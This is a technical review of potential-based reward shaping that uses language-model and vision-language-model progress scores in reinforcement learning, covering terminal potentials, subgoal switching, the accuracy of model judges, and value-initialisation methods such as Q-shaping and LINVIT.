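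Lin and colleagues call their learned score a potential function, but their method isn't potential-based shaping. To avoid hand-written rewards, they never give the agent the environment's reward. The agent's only reward is the score difference, apart from a small penalty per step (or, in one MuJoCo task, a penalty on the force it uses). The difference also leaves out the discount factor γ, although the agents used γ = 0.99.

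The two departures are connected. If the exact form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) were the only reward, and the potential were zero at the end of the episode, every policy would have the same return, −Φ(s₀). Policy invariance preserves only the task reward's ranking of policies, so without a task reward the agent has no basis for preferring one policy to another.

Leaving out γ is what gives the agent an incentive. As with the robot estimators that reward plain progress, each plain difference equals the exact form plus a direct reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′). In a task that doesn't end, the exact parts add up to −Φ(s₀), so the return is

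−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ⁻¹Φ(sₖ), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The weights (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹ add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of the scores of all the states the agent visits after s₀, minus the constant Φ(s₀). The optimal policy is to reach high-scoring states soon and stay in them. If the task never ends, using the score directly as the reward gives the same optimal policy, because the two rewards differ only by a constant factor and a potential-based term.

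The two differ in episodes that end. When the agent reaches the goal on step n, the plain differences add the goal's score and never subtract it. That leaves γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ), which is what the agent would have earned by staying in the goal forever. The direct reward stops when the episode ends. In the key task with γ = 0.9, no task reward and a scorer that gives the goal 1, the returns are:

| The only reward | Finish directly | Wait in the open doorway forever |
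|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 1.65 | 5.7 |
| Plain difference of scores | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = 0 at the goal | 0 | 0 |

A penalty per step can get an agent with the direct reward to leave the doorway, but in this example it must exceed about 0.56, and the right size depends on the scores. This fits Lin and colleagues' results in the grid with one locked door, where they tried several penalties and several extra discounts. The direct reward failed to train an agent at many of these settings, while the difference reward was much less sensitive to them. Their recommendation to use differences instead of raw scores is therefore sound when there is no task reward.

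They lack the protection that comes with a real potential. If the scorer wrongly rated the goal at 0.5, below the doorway's 0.6, finishing would be worth 0.49 under the plain difference and waiting would still be worth 0.57. The model's mistake would have changed the task by making waiting better than finishing. Müller and Kudenko (2026) make the same criticism, that agents trained this way can learn sub-optimal policies.

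In the grids, the step penalty could lead the agent to the goal even if the model's scores were wrong. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. With the exact form and a penalty per step, the scores would cancel, leaving only the penalty, so the best policy would be to reach the goal as quickly as possible. The same penalty would backfire in a task such as balancing a pole, because the agent could stop the penalties by dropping the pole, which ends the episode.

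### The end of the episode

Even with a real task reward, the exact form is safe only if the potential of the last state is zero. Grześ's slides on his 2017 paper give a counterexample. From the starting state, one action leads to a goal with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other leads to a goal with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent learns to prefer the goal with no reward. If both goals have a potential of 0, the rewards are 0 and 100 again. Grześ says that in his doctoral thesis he had set the shaping reward, rather than the potential, to zero on the step into the goal, which is the same mistake as in *AtomicRL*.

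A language model that scores progress will naturally give the finished task the highest score, so it is easy to leave a high potential on the goal. The programmer has to replace that score with 0, and do the same for any state where a failed attempt ends.

Time limits cause a problem that is harder to spot. Most training programs stop an attempt after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the last state's potential then stays in the return, and that the last state depends on the policy. Suppose the step through the doorway succeeds half the time and otherwise ends the episode with nothing. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of ten steps, trying at once is worth 0.49. Waiting in the doorway until time runs out is worth nothing in the original task, but the agent would keep 0.99¹⁰ × 0.6, or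 0.54, of potential, which is more than it would get by trying.

One solution is to set the potential to zero on the last step. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that this makes the potential depend on time as well as on the state. Setting it to zero is the right choice if the time limit is part of the task. If the limit is only a convenience and the task would otherwise continue, the learning algorithm can instead add its estimate of the last state's value to account for the missing future rewards. In the shaped task, that estimate already has Φ(s_H) subtracted from it, so the leftover term cancels without a special rule.

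*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that setting the last potential to zero gives every attempt that misses the goal the same return, however close it came. The shaping rewards still reflect progress at each step, but an algorithm that learns from whole returns can't use this information. The paper's method deliberately leaves the final potentials in place, which gives up the guarantee that zeroing them provides.

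### The size and level of the scores

Bradley-Terry scores have no natural scale, so a trained network can give the doorway a score of 3 when the reward for the goal is 1. Using these scores as the potential doesn't change the optimal policy, but the step into the goal now has a reward of 1 − 3 = −2. Waiting in the doorway gives −0.1 × 3 = −0.3 per step at γ = 0.9, for a discounted total of −3, so finishing is still better. But an untrained agent initially compares −2 with −0.3, and has to learn the long-term penalty for waiting before it will go through the door. VLM-PBRS avoids this by capping the potential at 0.9.

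The level of the scores matters as well as their spread. Adding 5 to every score is consistent with the same comparisons, but at γ = 0.9 it reduces the agent's reward by 0.5 on every step before the last and by 5 on the step into the goal. If all the scores are below zero, the agent instead gets a small reward for standing still, which is canceled out by the end of the episode. The theorem covers all these cases, so they only change how hard the task is to learn, but that is a good reason to fix the range of the scores before training starts.

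### Potentials that change during training

A scorer that keeps learning gives the same state different scores at different points in training. Devlin and Kudenko's proof allows this as long as the shaping reward uses the same score for a state when the agent enters it and when the agent next leaves it. This condition is easy to violate when an algorithm reuses old experience.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes a faulty way of updating stored rewards from a sound one. The faulty way recomputes only the arrival term. If the key scored 0.3 when the agent picked it up and the retrained scorer now gives it 0.5, the stored step "pick up the key" becomes worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while the stored step "drop the key" still has a reward of −0.3. After discounting, each round trip earns 0.18. The sound way, which VLM-PBRS uses,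 recomputes both terms with the current scorer, so the stored rewards form ordinary shaping with a fixed potential until the next retraining. Each retraining changes the potential, so the agent solves a series of slightly different problems that all have the same solution.

Bahrpeyma also cautions that the proof covers less than people often claim. When the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates, stored experience or current policy, the guarantee applies to an enlarged process that includes them, and it doesn't automatically carry over to the original task. One example is a scorer trained on images the agent collected. Within a single episode, the cancellation still works if the pairing is right, so slow or unstable learning is a more likely danger than a changed goal.

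### When the subgoal changes halfway

Scores can also change because the question does. In many systems a language model writes a list of subgoals, and the score measures progress towards the current one. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, offer a proof for this arrangement. Their agent observes the state s together with the current subgoal g. A language model returns a number from 0 to 1 for how close the agent is to completing g, and a constant times that number is the potential Φ(s, g). A checking program moves the agent to the next subgoal when it completes one, and the model can rewrite the plan during an episode. The shaping reward is

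γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

Their proposition states that for any bounded Φ, and any rule for switching subgoals based on s and g, the optimal policies remain optimal for the original task. The proof says that the sum telescopes. It does while the subgoal stays the same. But both terms use the old subgoal g, and after a switch, the next step subtracts the score of the same state for the new subgoal. The two don't match. Written out for a task that doesn't end, the total is

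−Φ(s₀, g₀) + Σ γᵗ[Φ(sₜ, gₜ₋₁) − Φ(sₜ, gₜ)], summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

Each bracket is zero unless the subgoal has just changed. When the agent completes a subgoal, the old subgoal scores about 1 and the new one scores near the bottom of its scale, so the agent keeps nearly the whole difference as reward. This is a direct bonus for completing subgoals, which potential-based shaping is supposed to avoid.

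The bonus can change the best policy. Take a version of the key task with an open passage that leads to the goal in two steps, and a language model that overlooks it and plans the route through the locked door, which takes three. A completed subgoal scores 1 and a newly started one 0.2. The starting state and the passage both score 0 for "fetch the key", and the potential is 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.9 the returns are:

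| Route | Task reward only | Old subgoal in both terms | Corrected form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open passage, two steps | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Key and door, three steps | 0.81 | 2.18 | 0.81 |

With Hounwanou and colleagues' reward, the agent should follow the model's plan even though it is longer, so the proposition is false as stated. Rewriting the plan makes the problem worse, because if the model keeps alternating between two subgoals, the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly by walking between them.

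The correction is small. The arrival term has to use the subgoal that will be current on the next step:

γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

Every score is now added once and subtracted once, whatever caused the switch. The history-based potentials in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* work the same way. Bahrpeyma likewise classifies a potential indexed by the current plan step as an ordinary fixed potential over a larger state.

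The corrected form shows a weakness in the scores. Completing a subgoal makes the potential drop from 1 to 0.2, so opening the door in the example gives a reward of −0.02. Counting the finished subgoals in the potential, as PRM4RL does, solves this. With a potential of (finished subgoals + score)/3, the three steps on the longer route give rewards of 0.36, 0.26 and 0.27, and the return is still 0.81.

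Hounwanou and colleagues checked their claim numerically on a task with three states and four different potentials, one of them far larger than the reward, and the best policy was the same each time. But the check included no change of subgoal, so it couldn't have exposed the problem. It also seems to have left the final state's potential in place. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a best return of 0.71. Setting the final potential to zero would give 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the difference of 0.81 is exactly γ² times the final potential. This didn't change the best policy for any of their four potentials, but it would have for a potential of −2 on the final state and 0 elsewhere. Finishing would then return −0.72, while moving back and forth between the first two states would return −0.47.

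Their small training experiment, on a MiniGrid task with a key and a door, didn't test the shaping either. They switched it off because scoring with a local model would have taken about two calls per step, or weeks of computing. The checking program also never recognized a completed subgoal in the three runs, because it looked for phrases like "pick up" while the model had written steps like "Turn left to face east again". The agent with the plan succeeded in 9.3% of attempts and the one without in 28.1%, but both had far too little training to tell them apart. The corrected form would have reduced the full experiment to one scoring call per step, because the program can save the new state's score for the new subgoal and subtract it at the next step.

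## How accurately do models judge progress, and what do their errors cost?

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy even when a model makes mistakes, but the shaping rewards speed up learning only if they mostly guide the agent towards the goal. Researchers have tested how often they do by having models compare states, write plans or score videos, then checking the answers against the true state of the task.

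### Choosing the better of two states

Lin and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of consecutive states from each of three grid worlds, with zero, one and two locked doors, and gave the models a text description of each state. Müller and Kudenko ran expert policies on seven robot tasks, took 100 images per task, and had a vision-language model compare every image with every other in both orders, for 10,000 comparisons per task. They counted the image with the object closer to its goal position as better. If the object hadn't moved, they chose the image with the gripper closer to the object.

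| Model | Tested | Best task | Worst task | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 100% (no door) | 98% (one door) | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 93% (no door) | 89% (one door) | 50% |
| Mixtral | 2024 | 76% (no door) | 60% (two doors) | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 69% (no door) | 54% (one door) | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 2026 | 75% (microwave) | 60% (light switch) | 49.5% |
| Ovis2 16B | 2026 | 59% (button) | 48% (drawer) | 49.5% |

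The network that learns from these labels can be more accurate than the labels. Mixtral ranked 76% of pairs correctly in the grid without doors, and the scorer trained on its answers ranked 89% correctly. But the smaller Llama was close to chance, at 54%, and its scorer reached only 55%.

Ovis2's low scores mostly come from order bias. It chose the second image in 81% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the task, although every image came first as often as second. On the window task, it compared 4,950 pairs in both orders and chose the first image only 639 times. A consistent verdict means preferring the same image in both orders, which requires choosing the first image once, so at most 639 pairs got one. For the other 87% or more, swapping the images changed which one Ovis2 preferred. Each of those pairs gave one right answer, the same as always choosing the second image, which would have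 given 4,950 right answers in total. Ovis2 gave about 5,470. The extra 520 must come from the consistent pairs, where each correct verdict adds one right answer to that baseline and each wrong one removes one. So at least about nine in ten of the consistent verdicts must have been correct.

This helps explain how labels with 55% accuracy could speed up learning on the window task. The contradictory labels mostly cancel out when the scorer is trained, and the few consistent ones give its scores a slope in the right direction. A model with the same accuracy that made the same mistake in both orders would be far more harmful.

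These accuracies may also flatter the models slightly, because the images came from expert runs. An untrained agent spends its time in stranger positions.

### Checking a plan against a correct one

Before training any agent, Hounwanou and colleagues had Qwen-2.5, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, write plans for 20 MiniGrid tasks, then compared the plans with their own lists of correct subgoals. On average, a plan covered 54.8% of the correct subgoals and included 5.3 subgoals that matched nothing on the list. The model's plans averaged 8 steps, while the correct ones averaged about 3.6.

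A program matched subgoals by word overlap, counting one as found if the model's version contained at least half of the important words in the correct one. As in the training experiment, the model tended to write small steps. A step like "Turn left to face the wall" may be sensible on the way to the key but counts as spurious. The 54.8% therefore partly measures wording, and there is no obvious chance level to compare it with.

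The extra steps would still affect a potential that counts finished subgoals. With 5.3 of 8 steps unmatched, about two-thirds of its total rise would come from steps that the correct plan leaves out.

### Scoring robots that fail

Testing a progress estimator on successful videos can easily overrate it, because progress in those videos rises with time and an estimator that tracked only elapsed time would score perfectly. GVL, a 2024 method, addresses this by shuffling the frames before the model scores them. *TOPReward* notes that GVL works far better with Gemini than with open models, partly because the model has to write a well-formatted number for every frame. Shuffling also doesn't add failures to the video.

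In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies. The robots sometimes drop things, retry or give up. Annotators marked when each part of the task was completed and when the robot undid it. The main test takes the 17,381 one-second steps in which true progress changed and checks whether an evaluator correctly reports a rise or a fall. Only 9.8% of the steps are falls, so a program that always answers "rise" would be right about 90% of the time. None of the 27 evaluators matched that, and the best, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right on 86.5% of the steps.

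The general models either compared two neighbouring frames or scored every frame of the whole video.

| Evaluator | Rises recognized | Falls recognized | Reported falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two frames | 92% | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 60% | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, two frames | 90% | 33% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 85% | 24% | 70% |
| Robometer | 87% | 26% | 18% |
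| RoboReward | 26% | 4% | 21% |
| Always "rise" | 100% | 0% | – |

The strongest models in the test missed about two-thirds of the falls when they compared frames, and three-quarters when they scored the whole video. RoboReward's five grades are too coarse to register most changes. Yet on successful videos its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with elapsed time, so a test that used only successes would make it look good at estimating progress.

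Models are much better at judging a whole attempt than at judging progress during one. When GPT-6.1 Sol scored all the attempts at a task, it gave the most complete one the highest final score in 85% of cases, whereas a random choice would have picked that attempt in 44%. This is useful for filtering data, but a potential function needs reliable scores throughout an attempt.

*D&A* (Memmel, Yin et al., 2026) shows how directly prompted models can go wrong on such videos. The researchers gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it for rewards for "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a program that measured how much the pixels changed between frames, so any movement counted as progress. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, a tendency to accept that the robot is doing what the instruction says.

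One remedy is a two-stage method in which the model describes the video without seeing the instruction, then judges the description against a written criterion for success. A test on 54 videos, half of them failures, used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the final scores rank the attempts correctly and around 0 if the scores are random. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.44 with a plain prompt and 0.67 with the two-stage method. Robometer scored 0.56, GVL 0.27 and TOPReward 0.24. Newer models also improve the results. On another benchmark, the method reached 0.71 with GPT-6 Astra and 0.73 with Gemini 4 Argon.

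### What the models get wrong

Some errors arise because the camera doesn't show the detail needed to judge progress. In one successful attempt from the 2026 robot benchmark, the robot put the object down outside the wrist camera's view, and most models gave the wrist video a much lower final score than the front video of the same attempt. Poorer views made 24 of the 26 evaluators perform worse. In 22 videos the task wasn't visible, yet six of the seven general models, when comparing two frames, rated 55% to 99% of the steps as progress. Their prompt forced a choice between better and worse, but Ovis2 could answer that there was no difference and did so in fewer than 1% of comparisons.

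A change of camera angle can also make a model's progress estimates less accurate. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed models a demonstration and one image from another moment of the task, and asked them to estimate how far along the task was in that image. When the image came from a different angle than the demonstration, the rank correlation between estimated and true progress fell from 0.84 to 0.51 for Qwen2.5-VL 72B. GPT-5's correlation was 0.89 whether or not the angle changed.

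Estimators can also fail to register when a robot undoes its own progress. In one video, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocked the shelf over, which took the true progress to zero. Of the nine estimators whose scores Liang and colleagues plotted, five fell almost to zero, but two ended higher than before. Training data may be part of the reason, since many estimators learn what a setback looks like from successful videos played backwards. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that these reversed videos can be physically implausible. For example, a bottle slipping out of a gripper doesn't move like a lift in reverse. They released 3,156 recordings of robots handling parcels and medicine bottles, with real mistakes and recoveries marked frame by frame.

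Models can also overrate dead ends that look close to the goal. In one *RoboReward* example, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it should have put it on. (The same model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened the drawer as instructed.) For the task "hit the enter key", Robometer gave nearly the same score to a successful press and to a gripper that hovered beside the key. Putting an object in the wrong place is especially hard to detect, because a neat placement looks like success unless the model checks it against the instruction. When the robot dropped something, which looks like a setback, the general models reported falls in progress clearly more often than usual. When it put something down at the wrong destination, none reported falls more than 4 percentage points above its usual rate.

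The last common error is getting the order of subgoals wrong. In a grid with a locked door, the agent may have to walk away from the goal to fetch the key, and a model that rates states by their distance to the goal will mark this as a mistake. That probably explains why the smaller Llama dropped from 69% to 54% when a door was added. In robot videos, different stages can look alike, so an image could come from when the task is 20% or 80% done. An estimator that averages the two will output 50%, which is wrong in both cases.

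### Perception errors in the newest models

How accurately a model judges progress depends partly on how well it sees, and recent test results are mixed. On *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% of questions about spatial relations correctly, such as which object is closer, while people answered 87.2% correctly on a different subset of the questions. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight leading models, with three tries each, all failed on 16% of the 2,876 items and on 62% of the counting items. GPT-6 Astra, tested later, led on about half of the abilities, but the best score on recognizing text content was only 45.3%.

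In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), 53% of 8,573 failures came from visual perception and only 5% from abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that when a model missed an object in an image, it usually missed it again every time it was called. In one test, a second call to GPT-6.1 exposed 4 of its 23 errors, while a call to a different model exposed 14.

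For visual errors, then, comparing two models seems a better use of extra calls than repeating the question to one.

### Flipping the labels on purpose

How much a model's errors harm learning depends on what other rewards the agent receives. In the grid with one locked door, Mixtral's scorer judged 74% of pairs correctly, yet agents trained only on its score differences failed. On the window task, Ovis2's labels were correct 55% of the time and still helped, because those agents also received the true task reward.

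Memmel and colleagues had a robot learn to put fruit in a bowl, starting from a policy that succeeded 10% of the time and usually grabbed an ice cream cone instead. When TOPReward's scores were used directly as the reward, they were high whether the robot picked up the cone or the banana, and the success rate ended at 5%. With the two-stage method's scores, the success rate reached 100% in about 90 minutes.

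To measure how labeling errors affect learning when the score is a potential, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that knew the correct answers for the door-opening task. The program flipped each label with a set probability, which they varied from 0 to 1, and they trained 20 agents for each setting. More accurate labels led to faster learning, and the gains began at 60% accuracy. Below 50%, agents tended to do worse at first than agents trained with only the sparse reward, since the potential was steering them away from the door. But they still learned the task, even when every label was wrong.

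The 60% isn't a general threshold, because the program's errors were random and a real model's often aren't. The task also limited the harm from errors. It gives a reward of 1 for every step the door stays open, so at γ = 0.99 an agent that holds it open for 400 steps earns a discounted return of about 98, while the potentials of any two states differ by at most 0.9. Wrong hints can therefore do much harm only before the first few successes.

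### Why did wrong labels beat no labels?

Oddly, agents with wrong labels eventually outperformed agents with only the sparse reward. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping made exploration more efficient even when it pointed the wrong way.

A plausible explanation for this is that the potential encourages exploration. Wiewiora proved that, for simple agents, adding a potential Φ has the same effect as starting the Q estimates at Φ, and the Φ used here is never negative. Even a useless scorer that rates every state at about 0.45 therefore makes the actions an agent has tried look slightly worse than those it hasn't, which pushes the agent to try the others. With neural networks the equivalence is only approximate, and the test didn't include a constant potential, which would have easily settled the question.

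The two groups also differed in memory size, which may help explain the advantage of wrong labels. According to the paper's list of settings, agents with VLM-PBRS kept their last 200,000 steps for training, while agents with the sparse reward kept their last million. Suppose an agent first opens the door at step 300,000. After another 100,000 steps, half of the smaller memory dates from after that success, but only a quarter of the larger one does, so the agent with the smaller memory may practise on its successes more often. Memory size can't fully explain the results, because the RL-VLM-F agents also had the smaller memory and did worse than the sparse reward on this task. Still, until someone repeats the test with equal memories, the advantage of wrong labels is weak evidence that any potential is better than none. The same caution applies to the small gains with Ovis2's labels on the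 door and the drawer.

### Why a harmless error can still ruin a training run

Hounwanou and colleagues note that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the 20-step combination lock, a random agent picks the right action half the time at each step and succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a slightly wrong potential lowers the chance of picking the right action to 40%, the agent succeeds about once in 91 million attempts, so it will almost certainly see no reward in a million attempts. With a slightly right potential that raises the chance to 60%, it succeeds about once in 27,000.

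A potential can also keep an agent stuck in a dead end. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to a spot beside a locked door, because the goal is visible behind it, and 0.3 to the route that leads to the key. A Q-learning agent with this potential behaves as if its initial value estimate for the spot by the door were 0.9. The agent gets no reward there, so the estimate shrinks, but slowly. With γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, each wasted step multiplies it by 1 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.999. The estimate needs about 1,100 such steps to fall from 0.9 to 0.3, where it matches the estimate for the other route. If the scorer overrates a hundred spots near the door in the same way, the agent needs roughly 110,000 steps to correct all the estimates. The theorem guarantees that it will do so with enough training, but if the researcher stops the run at 100,000 steps, the agent will still be staying near the door.

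## Can the heuristic go into the value function instead of the reward?

A shaping reward affects an agent's behaviour only after the agent has used it to update its estimates of how good each action is. A programmer can instead write the hint directly into those estimates. Wiewiora found in 2003 that the two methods are equivalent for the simplest agents, and the key task shows why.

### Two agents, two updates

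Suppose two Q-learning agents try the key task, each keeping a table with one value estimate for every state and action. The first agent's estimates start at 0, and it receives potential-based shaping on top of the task reward. The second agent's estimates start at Φ(s), and it receives only the task reward. Φ is 0 at the start, 0.3 with the key and 0.6 at the open door. With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, each update moves an estimate halfway to its target, which is the reward plus 0.9 times the best estimate in the next state.

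| | Shaping, entries start at 0 | No shaping, entries start at Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key: target | 0.27 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.27 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| Picking up the key: entry | 0 → 0.135 | 0 → 0.135 |
| Opening the door: target | 0.24 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.24 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| Opening the door: entry | 0 → 0.12 | 0.3 → 0.42 |

Each update changes both tables by the same amount, so they always differ by exactly Φ(s). To see why, write the second agent's estimates as Q + Φ. The error that drives its update is then

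r + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Moving the potentials next to r gives r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), which is the first agent's error. The agents also act alike, because the usual rules for choosing actions, including ε-greedy, depend only on the differences between action values. With the key in hand, the first agent's values are 0.12 for opening the door and 0 for dropping the key, and the second agent's are 0.42 and 0.3, so the difference is 0.12 for both.

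Wiewiora advised setting the initial values of tabular agents and leaving their rewards unchanged. This also avoids forgetting γ in the shaping reward, leaving a nonzero potential on the final state, or keeping outdated shaping rewards in memory.

### Why the result explains less for neural networks

Zhang and colleagues cite Wiewiora's result to explain the speed of PRM4RL, in which GPT-4o writes a progress function, even though PRM4RL trains neural networks. They argue that starting from Φ reduces the initial error in the value estimates. But the result only shows that an agent shaped with Φ and an agent whose value estimates start at Φ learn equally fast. Whether both learn faster than an agent that starts at zero depends on how close Φ is to V*. PRM4RL's Φ rises to 3 or 4, while the true value of a state shrinks with its distance from success. In the runs with γ = 0.8, a state 20 steps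 from success is worth about 1% of the success bonus, so unless the bonus is large, a Φ of 2 is further from the true value than zero is.

A network also has no separate entries, so an update for one state changes the estimates for others. A network that has learned to output Φ may therefore stop doing so for states the agent has not yet visited, whereas a shaping reward is added at every step. The equivalence still holds if the program keeps Φ outside the network and adds it to the output, because the algebra is then the same as for the table. However, PRM4RL's proof covers only table updates, and some of its agents used PPO, which has no Q estimates.

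*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict, since both agents must learn from the same sequence of samples. This requirement is less strict for tabular agents, because they choose actions the same way and so produce the same samples when given the same random draws.

Wiewiora also warned that a potential has the same known effects as initial values. If initial values are below the true values, an agent may need a number of steps exponential in the size of the task to find the goal. In a deterministic task, initial values that are too high keep the number of steps polynomial.

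*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) uses a network to set the initial values. Its method, Value Warmstart, trains a policy to copy advice generated with a language model, estimates the value V of each observation under that policy, and starts Q at V for every action. The agent begins with no preference between actions, as it would with a potential, and later training corrects V where the advice was poor.

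### Q-shaping: values for single actions

A potential gives every action in a state the same head start. A language model may know more, for instance that an agent holding the key should open the door and not drop the key. Wu (2024) makes this argument in *Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics*, where GPT-4 proposes values for pairs of states and actions. (The look-back advice that Bhambri and colleagues used does let a potential depend on the action, so the contrast with shaping is less sharp than Wu suggests.) A second paper by Wu (2024), *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping*, develops the idea into a full method:

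1. GPT-4o receives a code template, a description of the environment and its configuration file. It writes a function that returns example states and actions, each with a value: positive for actions worth trying, zero or negative for actions to avoid.
2. Twenty agents explore for 5,000 steps each, using TD3, an algorithm that trains a policy and Q functions side by side, as SAC does.
3. Each agent's Q network trains to reproduce the model's values, by minimizing the average of (model's value − network's value)².
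4. Each agent's policy network trains to move towards the good actions and away from the bad ones.
5. The agents explore for another 10,000 steps. The program then discards the ten worst, and the other ten continue with ordinary TD3.

Wu calls the method unbiased because the model's values enter only at step 3, and ordinary learning then overwrites them. The proof relies on the fact that the Q-learning update is a contraction, meaning that a full round of updates on the same data shrinks the largest difference between two Q functions to at most γ times its previous size. Two agents that learn from the same data therefore end up with the same estimates, whatever their initial estimates were.

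The estimates converge to the best values only for the steps the agent has recorded, and the hint influences which steps those are. The earlier paper acknowledges that if the data never include the best route, the gap persists throughout training. Suppose the model wrongly gives −1 to opening the door and 0 to dropping the key, and the agent acts at random 10% of the time. It then opens the door on only 5% of its visits. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a true value of 0.9, the estimate needs eight tries to rise above 0, which takes about 160 visits. TD3 can do worse because it explores by adding small random changes to its current action, so it may never try a very different one. The proof also assumes a finite number of states, but all of Wu's test tasks have continuous states.

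### What Wu's tests found

The tests covered 20 tasks: eight standard control problems, nine Meta-World tasks and three with simulated drones. Wu counted the steps needed to reach 80% of the best score that any baseline achieved. Q-shaping improved on the best baseline for each task by 17% on average, and on plain TD3 by 55%. On four Meta-World tasks, Wu also added the parts of the method in stages:

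| Steps needed | Close a door | Open a drawer | Sweep an object into a hole | Close a window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Failed | Failed | Failed | 760,000 |
| With value and policy training | 30,000 | 275,000 | 860,000 | 365,000 |
| And with the worst agents discarded | 25,000 | 265,000 | 790,000 | 215,000 |

The hints clearly helped, but no version uses the value training alone. Most of the gain could come from training the policy to copy suggested actions, which is a form of imitation. The published averages also favour Q-shaping because they include only the better ten of its twenty agents, while each baseline's average includes all ten of its runs.

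Wu's largest figure comes from a comparison with model-written rewards on the same four tasks. Q-shaping's peak performance was on average 254% higher than that of Text2Reward or Eureka, whichever did better, with gains from 39% on the door task to 406% on the drawer task. Eureka ran for a single round with 16 candidates, so the comparison left out its revision step. Wu also seems to have measured performance by the environment's own reward, which Q-shaping agents train on and the other agents don't. An agent usually scores better on the reward it trained on, so the 254% is weak evidence about whether a model's knowledge works better as values than as rewards.

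In the earlier paper, Wu tested whether agents could recover from bad advice by giving them false values that encouraged them to let a pendulum hang still, when the task was to swing it up. Wu introduced the false values at the start of training, midway, after the agent had mastered the task, or every 10,000 steps. The agents recovered each time, while agents that received the bad advice as a direct reward did not. However, the pendulum task gives an informative reward at every step, and plain TD3 masters it in about 5,000 steps, so experience could quickly correct the false values. A sparse-reward task would have been a harder test, and the experiment lacked the natural comparison, a potential built from the same bad advice.

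### A penalty for departing from the model's policy

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use a model's suggested policy, the probability it would give each action, in *How Can LLM Guide RL?* Their algorithm, LINVIT, changes how the agent computes the value of a state:

V(s) = the largest possible value of [Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) − λ KL(π ‖ π_model)], over all policies π

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if π matches the model's policy and grows as the two diverge. The number λ sets the price of disagreeing with the model. The policy that solves this gives each action a probability proportional to

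π_model(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

When the agent has learned nothing and all its Q estimates are equal, it follows the language model's preferences. As the differences between the estimates grow, they begin to outweigh those preferences.

In the key task, with the key in hand, opening the door is worth 0.9 and dropping the key is worth 0.73. If the model gives opening the door only a 10% chance and λ = 0.1, an agent that knows the true values opens the door 38% of the time. A fixed penalty can therefore distort the best policy, as a direct reward can. With λ = 0.02, the agent opens the door more than 99% of the time.

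Zhang and colleagues address this in their theorem by choosing λ to fit the model's quality. If the optimal policy has a divergence of at most D from the model's policy, then setting λ = ε/(2D) lowers the return by at most ε/2, and with enough training the result is within ε of optimal. They conclude that the number of attempts needed is proportional to D, although D appears only in their proof and not in the theorem's formula. In practice nobody knows D beforehand, since computing it requires the optimal policy. If the model gives a necessary action zero probability, D is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

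The experiments used a much simpler program, SLINVIT, which searches instead of learning values during training. It copies the environment, tries the model's top suggestions a few steps ahead in each copy, and picks the sequence with the best combination of estimated value and probability under the model. For household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, the value estimate was Python code that GPT-3 wrote to return the share of the goal's conditions already met. A person checked the code once. SLINVIT completed 97% of 134 tasks, compared with 92.5% for the best competing method, Reflexion, in which a model writes notes on its failed attempts. The code helped the search, but the theorem about learning remains untested.

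### A memory that adjusts the advantage

PPO learns from the advantage A(s, a), an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. With sparse rewards these estimates are close to zero early in training, so the policy has little to learn from. In *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a short student abstract at the AAAI 2026 conference, Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026) add a second term:

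adjusted advantage = A + ξU

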